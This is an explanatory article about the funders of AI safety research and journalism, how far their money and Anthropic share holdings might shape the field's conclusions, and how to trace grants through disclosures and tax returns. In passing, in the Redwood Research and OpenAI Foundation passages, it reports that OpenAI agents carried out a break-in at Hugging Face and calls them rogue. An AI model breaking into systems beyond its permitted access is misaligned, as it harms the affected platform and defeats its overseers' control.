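# Who Funds AI Safety Research and Journalism, and Whether the Money Shapes the Conclusions

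## What the dispute is about

AI safety organisations study, evaluate or campaign about serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. A few philanthropic funders pay for much of this work, and some also pay for journalism about AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Critics say the money has shaped the field's conclusions. Defenders say the funders back people who already held those views, and that the views should be judged on their evidence.

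The dispute is several years old, but it reached a general audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026); a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left rival OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. By mid-September, the US Department of War was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism", criticizing the movement behind much of the funding. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, had called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

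### The organisations and why they need gifts

Some AI safety organisations do technical research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, or how to understand what goes on inside them. Evaluators test companies' models or review their safety practices. Policy groups argue for rules such as independent audits and export controls. Campaigners appeal directly to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a campaign group, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. A few organisations train reporters or give newsrooms money to cover AI.

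Little of this work has a natural customer. It is hard to sell a firm the finding that its product is dangerous, and when the field began, universities had no place for it either. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the field to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, at first to speed AI up. A small circle of private donors kept the early groups running. With no curriculum or degree in the field, donors had to back individuals and teams without the usual signs of credibility, and they paid for the courses, forums and training programmes that a university department would normally provide. Open Philanthropy started its AI risk programme in 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023. Campos and Schiff judge that the effect of this money is hard to overstate, and that it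 let the funder express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels".

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI agents behind a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A group like this could seek contracts with AI companies or governments instead, but it would then depend on them.

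### Effective altruism and existential risk

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good. It began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Much of the movement's work since then has had nothing to do with AI. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, a defence of the movement, Olvera (2026) credits it with saving about 340,000 lives through charities that hand out bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A.

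An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some effective altruists came to think that preventing such risks should take priority over more immediate causes, a view called longtermism, and they counted advanced AI among these risks, along with nuclear war and pandemics. In 2023, more than 350 executives, engineers and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that grouped extinction from AI with the same two risks. Effective altruists disagree about how likely it is. Olvera writes that many of them, including people who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

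### Did donors manufacture the fear?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry, has made this accusation the longest. In *2023*, a Techdirt review of that year's AI panic, she described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" that effective altruists had funded with half a billion dollars since 2014. She later mapped hundreds of groups, put the donors' total above $1 billion, and concluded that the effort was "top down" rather than grassroots.

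David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the idea its best-known name in November 2025. Citing her research, he wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. This is weak evidence because the two countries also differ in their press, their politics and much else, and the poll cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the donors' spending.

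Others have aimed the accusation at particular people. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), written by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel a week after Coxon's resignation, describes Coxon as a longtime believer whose network helped him choose his timing, though it grants that the fear "seems heartfelt". Weiss-Blatt gives stronger evidence in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The funder's own description of the grant shows that it paid for a message, but not whether the Center already believed it.

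Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied to Sacks in Fortune that technology and science have greatly improved human lives and that AI could do the same, but that it also carries "unprecedented risks", a view "shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The spokesperson said the organisation therefore supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing those risks. This may well be an accurate statement of motive, but it does not address how the money affects the people who receive it.

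Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map share a vocabulary but are "more fragmented and less sinister" than a machine. He argued that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. He also argued that the agreement of some wealthy people that a risk is serious is no reason to doubt it.

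The last of these points is logically correct, since a claim about AI is true or false whoever paid to publish it. But most readers cannot check the claim themselves and have to decide how far to trust the person making it, and the funding is relevant to that decision. Adelstein's description of public worry now looks dated. Forlini cites a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, though that figure alone does not show who persuaded them.

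Opponents of AI regulation also have money behind them. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons to want AI unregulated have been spreading the story that the AI safety movement was bought. Johnston concedes that the groups warning about AI are well funded and deserve the same scepticism as any other interest group.

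### Do AI companies gain from it?

Other critics argue that the AI companies themselves are behind the alarm. *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times, argues that AI firms invoke unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow suspects that the American AI giants want to stop fighting one another and be protected from China. On the right, the columnist Ann Coulter expresses the same suspicion in the title of her piece, *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (Coulter, 2026).

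These writers make different claims, which Alexander (2026) distinguishes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. One is that the warnings are advertising, because a product powerful enough to end the world must also be able to do office work. An essayist in Undark, for example, wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing." Another is that the warnings distract from more immediate harms. The most popular is that the warnings will frighten governments into letting only a few large, well-connected firms build AI.

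Alexander thinks all of them are false, and his evidence is good but limited. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed and when he had no job in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

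All this makes it hard to believe that executives invented the fear, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that they profit from a fear they sincerely hold. Someone can believe for a decade that AI is dangerous and still favour the version of a law that suits his own company. Stoller's argument in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) requires only that possibility, because the more immediate danger in Stoller's view is letting the people who build AI decide how the public governs it.

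The accusation against companies is also hard to reconcile with the one against donors, because Sacks thinks fear of AI hurts the industry, while Ahmed thinks the industry is using it. The rebuttals conflict too. Several of the people Alexander cites as evidence against a corporate plot, including Kokotajlo, left companies to start nonprofits of the kind that Weiss-Blatt puts on her map. The surveyed academics are better evidence, because most of them depend on neither the companies nor the donors.

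One way to reconcile the two is that the donors and the builders belong to the same movements. In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, an October 2026 essay in Talking Points Memo, the site's founder, Josh Marshall, begins with an industry that calls its product both inevitable and possibly fatal. He finds effective altruists, longtermists and so-called rationalists, an allied online community devoted to clear thinking, both among AI's developers and among those sounding the alarm. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) also criticizes this closeness, but objects that it leaves the movement unable to oppose the companies. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, an insider turned critic, expected Anthropic's stock market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars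 and argued that this should worry people.

### Does the money crowd out present harms?

Researchers in AI ethics, a field that developed around discrimination, transparency and the power of those who own the systems, argue that extinction risk takes too much of the limited attention and money available. Their complaint does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, objects in a position paper that longtermist reasoning directs attention "onto imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers" and away from immediate effects that are harder to count. When the 2023 extinction statement appeared, a critic in The Nation responded that there was no existential threat and pointed to discrimination and other immediate risks.

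Critics often combine this complaint with the one against companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI firms with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to call for more research. Tobacco companies sowed doubt about a harm that scientists had found, whereas the AI industry, he writes, "floods the zone" with harms that may come later.

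Crowding out is difficult to prove because it is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If the large donors had never heard of AI risk, they might have funded work on biased algorithms or bought more bednets. Attention is easier to observe, and the evidence on it is mixed. Campos and Schiff credit AI ethics with "unusual success" in policy because government documents on AI strategy very commonly include long sections on ethical implications. That counts against the idea that talk of extinction had pushed present harms off the official agenda, at least up to the early 2020s. It does not show that ethics researchers could get funding as easily as safety researchers.

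### Capture and its near relations

Critics most often use the word "captured", and they mean several different things by it. Here, ideological capture means that a body's conclusions follow the outlook of those it depends on and would stay the same despite contrary evidence. Both conditions are necessary. A researcher who agrees with a funder for good reasons looks the same as a captured one until evidence appears that should change both the researcher's and the funder's minds. The table compares ideological capture with four other terms and gives an invented example of each.

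| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological capture | Conclusions follow the outlook of those a body depends on and would survive contrary evidence | A group whose funder expects catastrophe treats a dangerous result as proof of danger, and a harmless one as proof that the model is hiding something |
| Conflict of interest | A tie that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does | An evaluator tests a company's model while the evaluator's main donor owns shares in that company |
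| Sponsorship bias | Funded work favours its sponsor more than comparable unfunded work does | Trials that a drug's maker pays for favour the drug more often than similar trials that a government pays for |
| Selection effect | What a field says changes because of who gets funding, and nobody changes their mind | A donor funds ten researchers who expect disaster and none who doubts it |
| Regulatory capture | A regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees | An agency lets the largest AI companies draft a licensing rule that only they can afford to meet |

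A conflict of interest exists before any work is written, and the work can still be completely honest. Sponsorship bias is a pattern across many studies, so a single report cannot show it. Regulatory capture, which Ahmed and Coulter fear, happens to public authorities rather than nonprofits, although a nonprofit can contribute to it.

The selection effect deserves more notice than it gets. If funders back people who already believed AI was dangerous, as their defenders usually say, nobody has sold an opinion. But the funding still increases the number of people expressing that opinion, so a reader who judges the question by counting experts will get a distorted answer.

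Marshall describes a case that shows how hard the labels are to apply. A friend had sent him a report on AI risk from the RAND Corporation, a think tank with long ties to the US government. He thought its recommendations sensible, but then noticed that its footnotes led overwhelmingly to Yudkowsky, Ord, MacAskill, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the institutes around them. He calls this a "garbage-in, garbage-out problem" in Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* and says he no longer knows whom to trust. The footnotes show that the report drew on a narrow circle. It may have done so because funding had enlarged that circle, because few others had written on the subject, or because the circle's work was the best available, and only the first explanation involves money.

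### The questions, in order

Someone assessing a report, safety evaluation or article should first find out who paid for it, including both the donor and the grantmaker if they are different people. The next step is to find out how much the recipient depends on the money. A grant that covers a twentieth of a budget gives its funder far less leverage than one the recipient needs to stay open. The reader then needs to identify a specific way the money could have altered this piece of work, such as by affecting the choice of topic or staff, the wording of a conclusion, or a decision not to publish. If there is no plausible way the money could have affected the finding, even a large grant is a weak reason to doubt it.

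The last question is what would show that funding influenced the conclusions, and readers should decide this before they examine the evidence. It might be a draft that changed after the funder saw it, or a series of conclusions that never went against the funder's interests in a field where the evidence is mixed.

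## The funders and the fortunes behind them

### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

The largest source of money for AI safety work is the fortune Dustin Moskovitz made as a co-founder of Facebook. In 2011 he and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched a foundation called Good Ventures to give the fortune away. They never hired staff for the foundation and instead worked with GiveWell, which researches how much good charities do per dollar, on a project that became Open Philanthropy and later Coefficient Giving. Typically, Coefficient's staff find a recipient and recommend the size of the grant, and the couple supply the money.

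Tuna chairs Coefficient, and Alexander Berger has been its chief executive since 2023. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna described hiring grantmakers with deep expertise and trusting their judgment. She had spent most of her time on global health, and came to feel the urgency of AI risk only after years of watching the technology improve and listening to the colleagues closest to it. If her account is right, the staff persuaded the donor, and the programme staff's outlook deserves at least as much scrutiny as the couple's.

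Some of those staff have had close ties to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and the couple gave OpenAI's nonprofit arm $30 million in 2017, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025). Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes these and other ties, and discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

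*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said he expected it to give $2 billion in 2026. Both figures cover more than AI safety. About half of the 2026 money is a $1 billion allocation to GiveWell's recommended health charities, which Coefficient calls a one-off surge, and the rest is shared between AI safety, farm animals, scientific research and many other causes. Tuna says the AI programme aims to learn what the most advanced systems can do (which includes paying for journalism), develop technical and policy safeguards, and train people to work on both.

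Coefficient changed its name partly to attract other donors, who gave more than $200 million through it in 2025. Berger said its total for that year was about a tenth of what the Gates Foundation spends, and his comparisons imply roughly $0.8 billion to $1 billion. So other donors supplied perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the money, and the organisation still depends mostly on one couple.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

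Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa and then helped build Skype (Fortune, 2020). He used his Skype money to back more than 100 startups, among them Anthropic and DeepMind, the laboratory Google bought in 2014. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" about safety, and he now thinks the plan failed.

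Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where panels of recommenders assess applications and he supplies most of the money. In 2020 he promised to give away each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. His minimum for 2024 was $42 million, and he reported $51 million in grants. He gives much less than Coefficient, but groups that Coefficient turns down can apply to his fund.

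*Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tallinn told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training "needs to stop". An investor who wanted only to protect his Anthropic shares would be unlikely to call for a halt. But Tallinn would let companies keep selling their current models during it, which could also protect the companies already in the lead.

### The Future of Life Institute and Buterin's gift

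Tallinn also helped found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, with the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre and others. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants with a $10 million gift in 2015. The institute stayed small until 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu coins with a paper value of about $665 million. The coin had begun as a joke, and its makers had sent Buterin half the supply without asking. Memecoin prices fall quickly when a large holder sells, so the paper value is a poor guide to how much the institute could spend.

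The gift made the institute a funder as well as a campaigner, and its leaders decide who gets the grants. Buterin gave the money all at once, so he has less leverage over the institute than a donor who renews a grant every year. Groups that rely on the institute's grants are more exposed to pressure from it, because it can decline to renew them.

### Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences

Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in London in 2018, advises several wealthy donors and runs pooled funds for them, including for AI safety. This makes the money harder to trace than a single donor's, since a recipient may know that Longview recommended a grant but little about the donor who paid for it.

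Macroscopic Ventures, formerly called the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Polaris Ventures, makes investments and grants. As the Center for Emerging Risk Research, it gave $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people.

Schmidt Sciences spends the fortune of Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, and his wife, Wendy, mostly on academic science. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. Many of the projects are at universities, where researchers have salaries and other sources of grants, so they depend less on Schmidt Sciences.

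### The rise and fall of the FTX Future Fund

For nine months in 2022, Open Philanthropy had a rival in the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the fund in February and promised to give at least $100 million within the year, and possibly $1 billion. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, led its small team, and William MacAskill advised it. By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million, some of it through more than 100 regranters, people who received budgets from the fund to make their own grants.

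In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw deposits that FTX did not have. The fund's team resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Groups that had hired staff because they were promised grants never received the money, and groups that had already been paid faced demands to return it. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, said it would return its $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's best-known projects, agreed to repay almost $27 million. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

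The fund did not last long enough to shape many conclusions, but its collapse left the field more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists have since learned not to rely too much on any one funder. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that Anthropic's staff are a safer source, because nobody could claw back donations of shares they had earned legitimately, even if the AI industry collapsed. He is right about past gifts, but recipients would still lose future ones in a collapse.

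### Funders with other priorities

Some large foundations fund work on AI with a different emphasis. Ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, formed a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first $8 million in grants. Most recipients got $500,000, including the AI Now Institute, for policy research on labour, climate and government, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, for community-driven research. The Pulitzer Center got the same amount to help journalists report on AI. The coalition set aside another $10 million for an open call.

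These grants weaken the complaint that all the money goes to work on extinction risk. Researchers who work on present harms also have rich potential backers, and Ford alone has an endowment of $16 billion. The coalition has promised a large sum, but the $8 million it had handed out by then was less than a quarter of Coefficient's single grant to Redwood Research.

The OpenAI Foundation differs from all of these because it controls the AI company that its wealth comes from. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board then. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.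 One of its main areas is what it calls AI resilience, which Berger says overlaps with work Coefficient funds.

Governments are an alternative to private funders, and the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. But some public programmes have private partners, so a government's name on a grant doesn't rule out private backing. The institute's Alignment Project, a research fund that opened in 2025 with £15 million, had backing from Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. In the United States, the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on safe AI with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

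### Who owns shares in AI companies

In early 2021 Dario Amodei approached Tallinn while looking for investors in his new company, Anthropic, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led the company's first large funding round that May, which raised $124 million. Anthropic's announcement also named Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic, as investors. Four of the funders described above, or the people behind them, therefore invested in the same round.

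A second group of shares came out of the bankruptcy of FTX, which had invested $500 million in Anthropic. To repay customers, the bankruptcy estate sold most of that stake for $884 million in 2024 and later sold the rest for about $450 million. Ford and Omidyar were among the buyers, so two members of Humanity AI have also owned part of Anthropic. Share ownership is therefore not limited to the existential-risk funders, as some critics have assumed it is.

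| Funder | AI company | How the funder got the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | Anthropic | Bought in the May 2021 round; moved to a nonprofit in 2025 |
| Tallinn | Anthropic | Led the May 2021 round |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Anthropic | Bought in the May 2021 round, under an earlier name |
| Eric Schmidt | Google; Anthropic | Earned as Google's chief executive; bought in the May 2021 round |
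| Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network | Anthropic | Bought from the FTX estate in 2024 |
| OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI | Received in the October 2025 restructuring |

Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic has drawn the most criticism. He was a non-voting observer on its board, and a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) describes him as worried that the company and the technology are moving too fast. In 2025 the couple moved the shares, then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit. Their spokesperson said they did it to avoid profiting personally, but did not name the nonprofit. The transfer prevents them from getting richer from these shares, but a conflict of interest remains because the amount available for charity still rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. This matters for any evaluator that both tests Anthropic's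 models and takes the couple's money.

Bass (2026), a critic of the field who posted what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, valued the stake at more than $7.7 billion and said Good Ventures Foundation held it. The value is plausible, since it implies a rise of about fifteenfold, and Anthropic's valuation rose sixteenfold from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to roughly $1 trillion at its last private price. The same shares would be worth about $11 billion at the November 2026 offer price. It is less certain that Good Ventures holds the stake, because that does not fit easily with the fact that a spokesperson declined to name the nonprofit.

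Public filings may not settle either point. A private foundation has to list its investments on Form 990-PF, its yearly US tax return, so a 2025 transfer to Good Ventures Foundation should appear in that year's return. If the shares went to a different kind of nonprofit, it would not have to itemise them in its return. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it sells shares to the public, is a better source on the founders than on early backers. US rules require a company to name its directors, its top executives, anyone selling in the offering and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A stake of $7.7 billion in a company worth $1 trillion is less than 1%, which is below that threshold.

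The couple's fortune came from Facebook, now Meta, which builds AI models that compete with Anthropic's. If they still hold Meta shares, they have a financial interest in both companies, which the attention to Anthropic can obscure.

### The money expected from Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, published a forecast that much of the later discussion relies on. She added up the OpenAI Foundation's assets, the shares that Anthropic's founders had promised to give away, and the shares that its employees were likely to give, and got a total of about $370 billion. She assumed that the owners would pay out a tenth of this each year, or $37 billion. Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year is the same calculation rounded up, so it isn't a second estimate. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations and noted that it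 was still less than 10% of American giving.

Annual giving depends as much on the payout rate as on the size of the pools. US law requires private foundations to distribute only about 5% of their assets a year, and at that rate Ransohoff's total yields $18.5 billion annually. Donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that many Anthropic employees use, have no minimum payout. Ransohoff wrote that annual giving could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. Reaching that amount would require donors to pay out about 13.5% of the doubled total each year.

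When Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, its share price replaced some of these guesses. Citing the filing, Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares and have each pledged to give away 80% of their own. At the offer price of $83 a share, that pledge was worth $112 billion, compared with Transformer's March estimate of $37.8 billion.

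*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes two further pools. The first is a Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October and gave 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total. The second consists of shares pledged by employees, which TechCrunch values at about $23 billion at $95 each, and about $53 billion in matching shares that Anthropic would add. Anthropic gives three shares for every one donated by longer-serving staff and one for every one donated by newer staff. Together the three pools contain about 3 billion shares, so each $1 increase in the share price adds about $3 billion. The table values them at the offer price, at the close on November 23, and at about $120, close to where Fortune put the shares on December 4.

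| Pool | At $83 | At $87.64 | At about $120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | $118bn | $162bn |
| Employees' pledges and company match | $66bn | $70bn | $96bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $74bn | $102bn |
| Total | $248bn | $262bn | $360bn |
| A tenth of the total, per year | $25bn | $26bn | $36bn |

The OpenAI Foundation's stake, at its October 2025 value of $130 billion, would add $13 billion a year. The total would then be about $38 billion at the offer price, very near Ransohoff's original forecast, and about $49 billion at the December price. The match is partly luck, because her forecast did not include the Public Benefit Fund, which did not yet exist.

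These are estimates of what people have said they will give. In its S-1, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates or recipients. Without them, the yearly figure at the offer price falls from $38 billion to about $27 billion. Little of the money can be given away soon. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait until that November, and the company has announced no timetable for its fund. The fund could grow, because the board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by half, first at about $124.50 a share.

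The founders will not lose control of the company by giving their shares away. A special share gives them, as a group, 50.1% of the votes on most matters, though a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board. A founder could donate 98% of his or her stock and still have a say in how the group votes. The shares that Anthropic adds to employees' gifts carry no votes, so charities that hold them will gain from the company's success without any say in how it is run.

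Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The philosopher Peter Singer hopes much of it will go to fighting extreme poverty, and Anthropic has suggested that its fund could give money directly to people, including workers affected by AI. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what to expect, because Anthropic's donors are a collection of individuals. Even a small share would change the field. Five percent of $25 billion a year is $1.25 billion, more than Coefficient gave to all of its causes in 2025.

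That money would also tie the field's budget to the companies it studies. The Next Web points out that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for independent scrutiny, possibly just when the need for it grew. Moskovitz's Facebook fortune never depended on Anthropic's share price.

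## Tracing who paid and adding up the totals

No single public record shows who paid for a particular report, so a reader has to combine several. The quickest order is to start with the recipient's own funding page, then search the funder's grant database, then read the tax returns of both, and finally check databases that others have compiled from these sources.

| Record | What it shows | How late it appears | What it omits |
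|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's funding page | Donors the recipient chooses to name, sometimes with amounts | No deadline | Small gifts and, often, the value of contracts |
| Funder's grant database | Recipient, date and amount | A few months, in Coefficient's case | Grants the funder withholds, and everyone else's money |
| Form 990 (public charities) | Income, spending, leaders' pay, grants made | Up to 10½ months after the year ends, plus posting time | Donors' names |
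| Form 990-PF (private foundations) | Every grant, investments, names of large contributors | The same | Gifts the donor makes by other routes |
| Compiled databases | Many funders and recipients side by side | Depends on the last update | Whatever the underlying sources missed |

### The recipient's own list

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, voluntarily discloses detailed information about its finances. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, with a date for each and an amount for all but one. The listed amounts total $50.1 million since June 2022, of which $47.8 million came from Coefficient. Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which a list of donors would not show.

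Epoch gives less detail about its customers. It says it receives some funding from large AI companies, and it names Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the organisations it has worked with. This work has included evaluating models for Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch doesn't give amounts for its work with these organisations and may leave out engagements under $30,000, so readers can't tell whether such companies supply 1% of its income or 20%.

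Even a list this good needs some interpretation. Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which together gave Epoch $1.2 million, have separate entries, although Tallinn supplies most of the fund's money. The newest entry, $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, is probably only the first of three yearly payments. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a renewal for Epoch of $68 million over three years, and a third of that is $22.7 million.

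Many recipients publish only their funders' names or logos. A page with ten logos suggests that ten funders give similar amounts, when one of them may be paying for nearly everything.

### What Coefficient publishes and withholds

Coefficient Giving keeps a database for each of its funds and usually adds a grant within a few months. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the databases hold "the vast majority" of what the funds have given. Some entries combine similar grants, and staff sometimes wait to publish a grant until the recipient has announced it. In rare cases Coefficient leaves a grant out because publicity could endanger the recipient, invade its privacy or make its work much less effective, especially in sensitive political or legal settings.

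The political exception matters most to someone checking a policy group. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, an earlier version of the policy, explained that some recipients worked on contentious issues and that details of their work could help opponents prepare. This is understandable, but it means the missing grants are more likely to concern political fights than, for example, mathematics. A policy group's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that Coefficient did not fund it.

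Open Philanthropy used to tell the public much more about each grant. Its *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant* describes how staff once published an in-depth account of most grants and thought it valuable to include their hopes and reservations. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced the end of that default. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about AI risk that still only outlined the funder's reasoning, and he had received little useful criticism from general readers. He also thought openness carried risks in controversial areas such as AI, where some people would see the funder as alarmist. The staff began to avoid the word "transparency" because it seemed to promise completeness.

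In August 2017 Open Philanthropy also generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grant recipients and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives the privacy of staff and recipients as one reason. In 2023 the funder stopped naming most individual grant recipients and deleted names from some older pages. In mid-2025 it stopped writing the short summaries that had accompanied most grants.

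Coefficient still publishes more than many wealthy donors. Kavate (2024), in *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?*, found that many of America's biggest individual donors offer no grant database, and that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had no websites for their philanthropy. But all of Coefficient's changes reduced what it discloses, and the loss of the relationship disclosures matters most for judging influence.

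Open Philanthropy now handles those disclosures internally. Each employee who investigates grants keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could matter, and updates it at least once a year. The organisation's lawyers then decide what to do about each serious conflict. They may require the employee to tell whoever approves the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or withdraw from the investigation. This could work well, but nobody outside can check it, and a typical grant now needs only one person's active approval besides the investigator's. A reader who searches for such a tie and finds nothing therefore has little evidence that none exists.

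### What tax returns add

American nonprofits must file yearly returns, and most are free to read on the tax agency's website or on Nonprofit Explorer, a search tool from the news organisation ProPublica. Most American AI safety organisations are public charities and file Form 990, which shows their income, spending, assets, leaders' pay and any grants of more than $5,000 to American organisations. For grants abroad, the form usually gives a region instead of the recipient's name. To find money moving between affiliates, readers can check Schedule R, an attachment that lists related organisations.

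A charity reports its large donors to the tax agency on Schedule B of Form 990 but may remove their names and addresses from the public copy. The amounts often remain, and they can be enough to identify a donor. If the public copy lists an unnamed donor who gave $4,132,488, and a funder's database lists a grant of the same amount to the same charity in the same year, that funder is almost certainly the donor.

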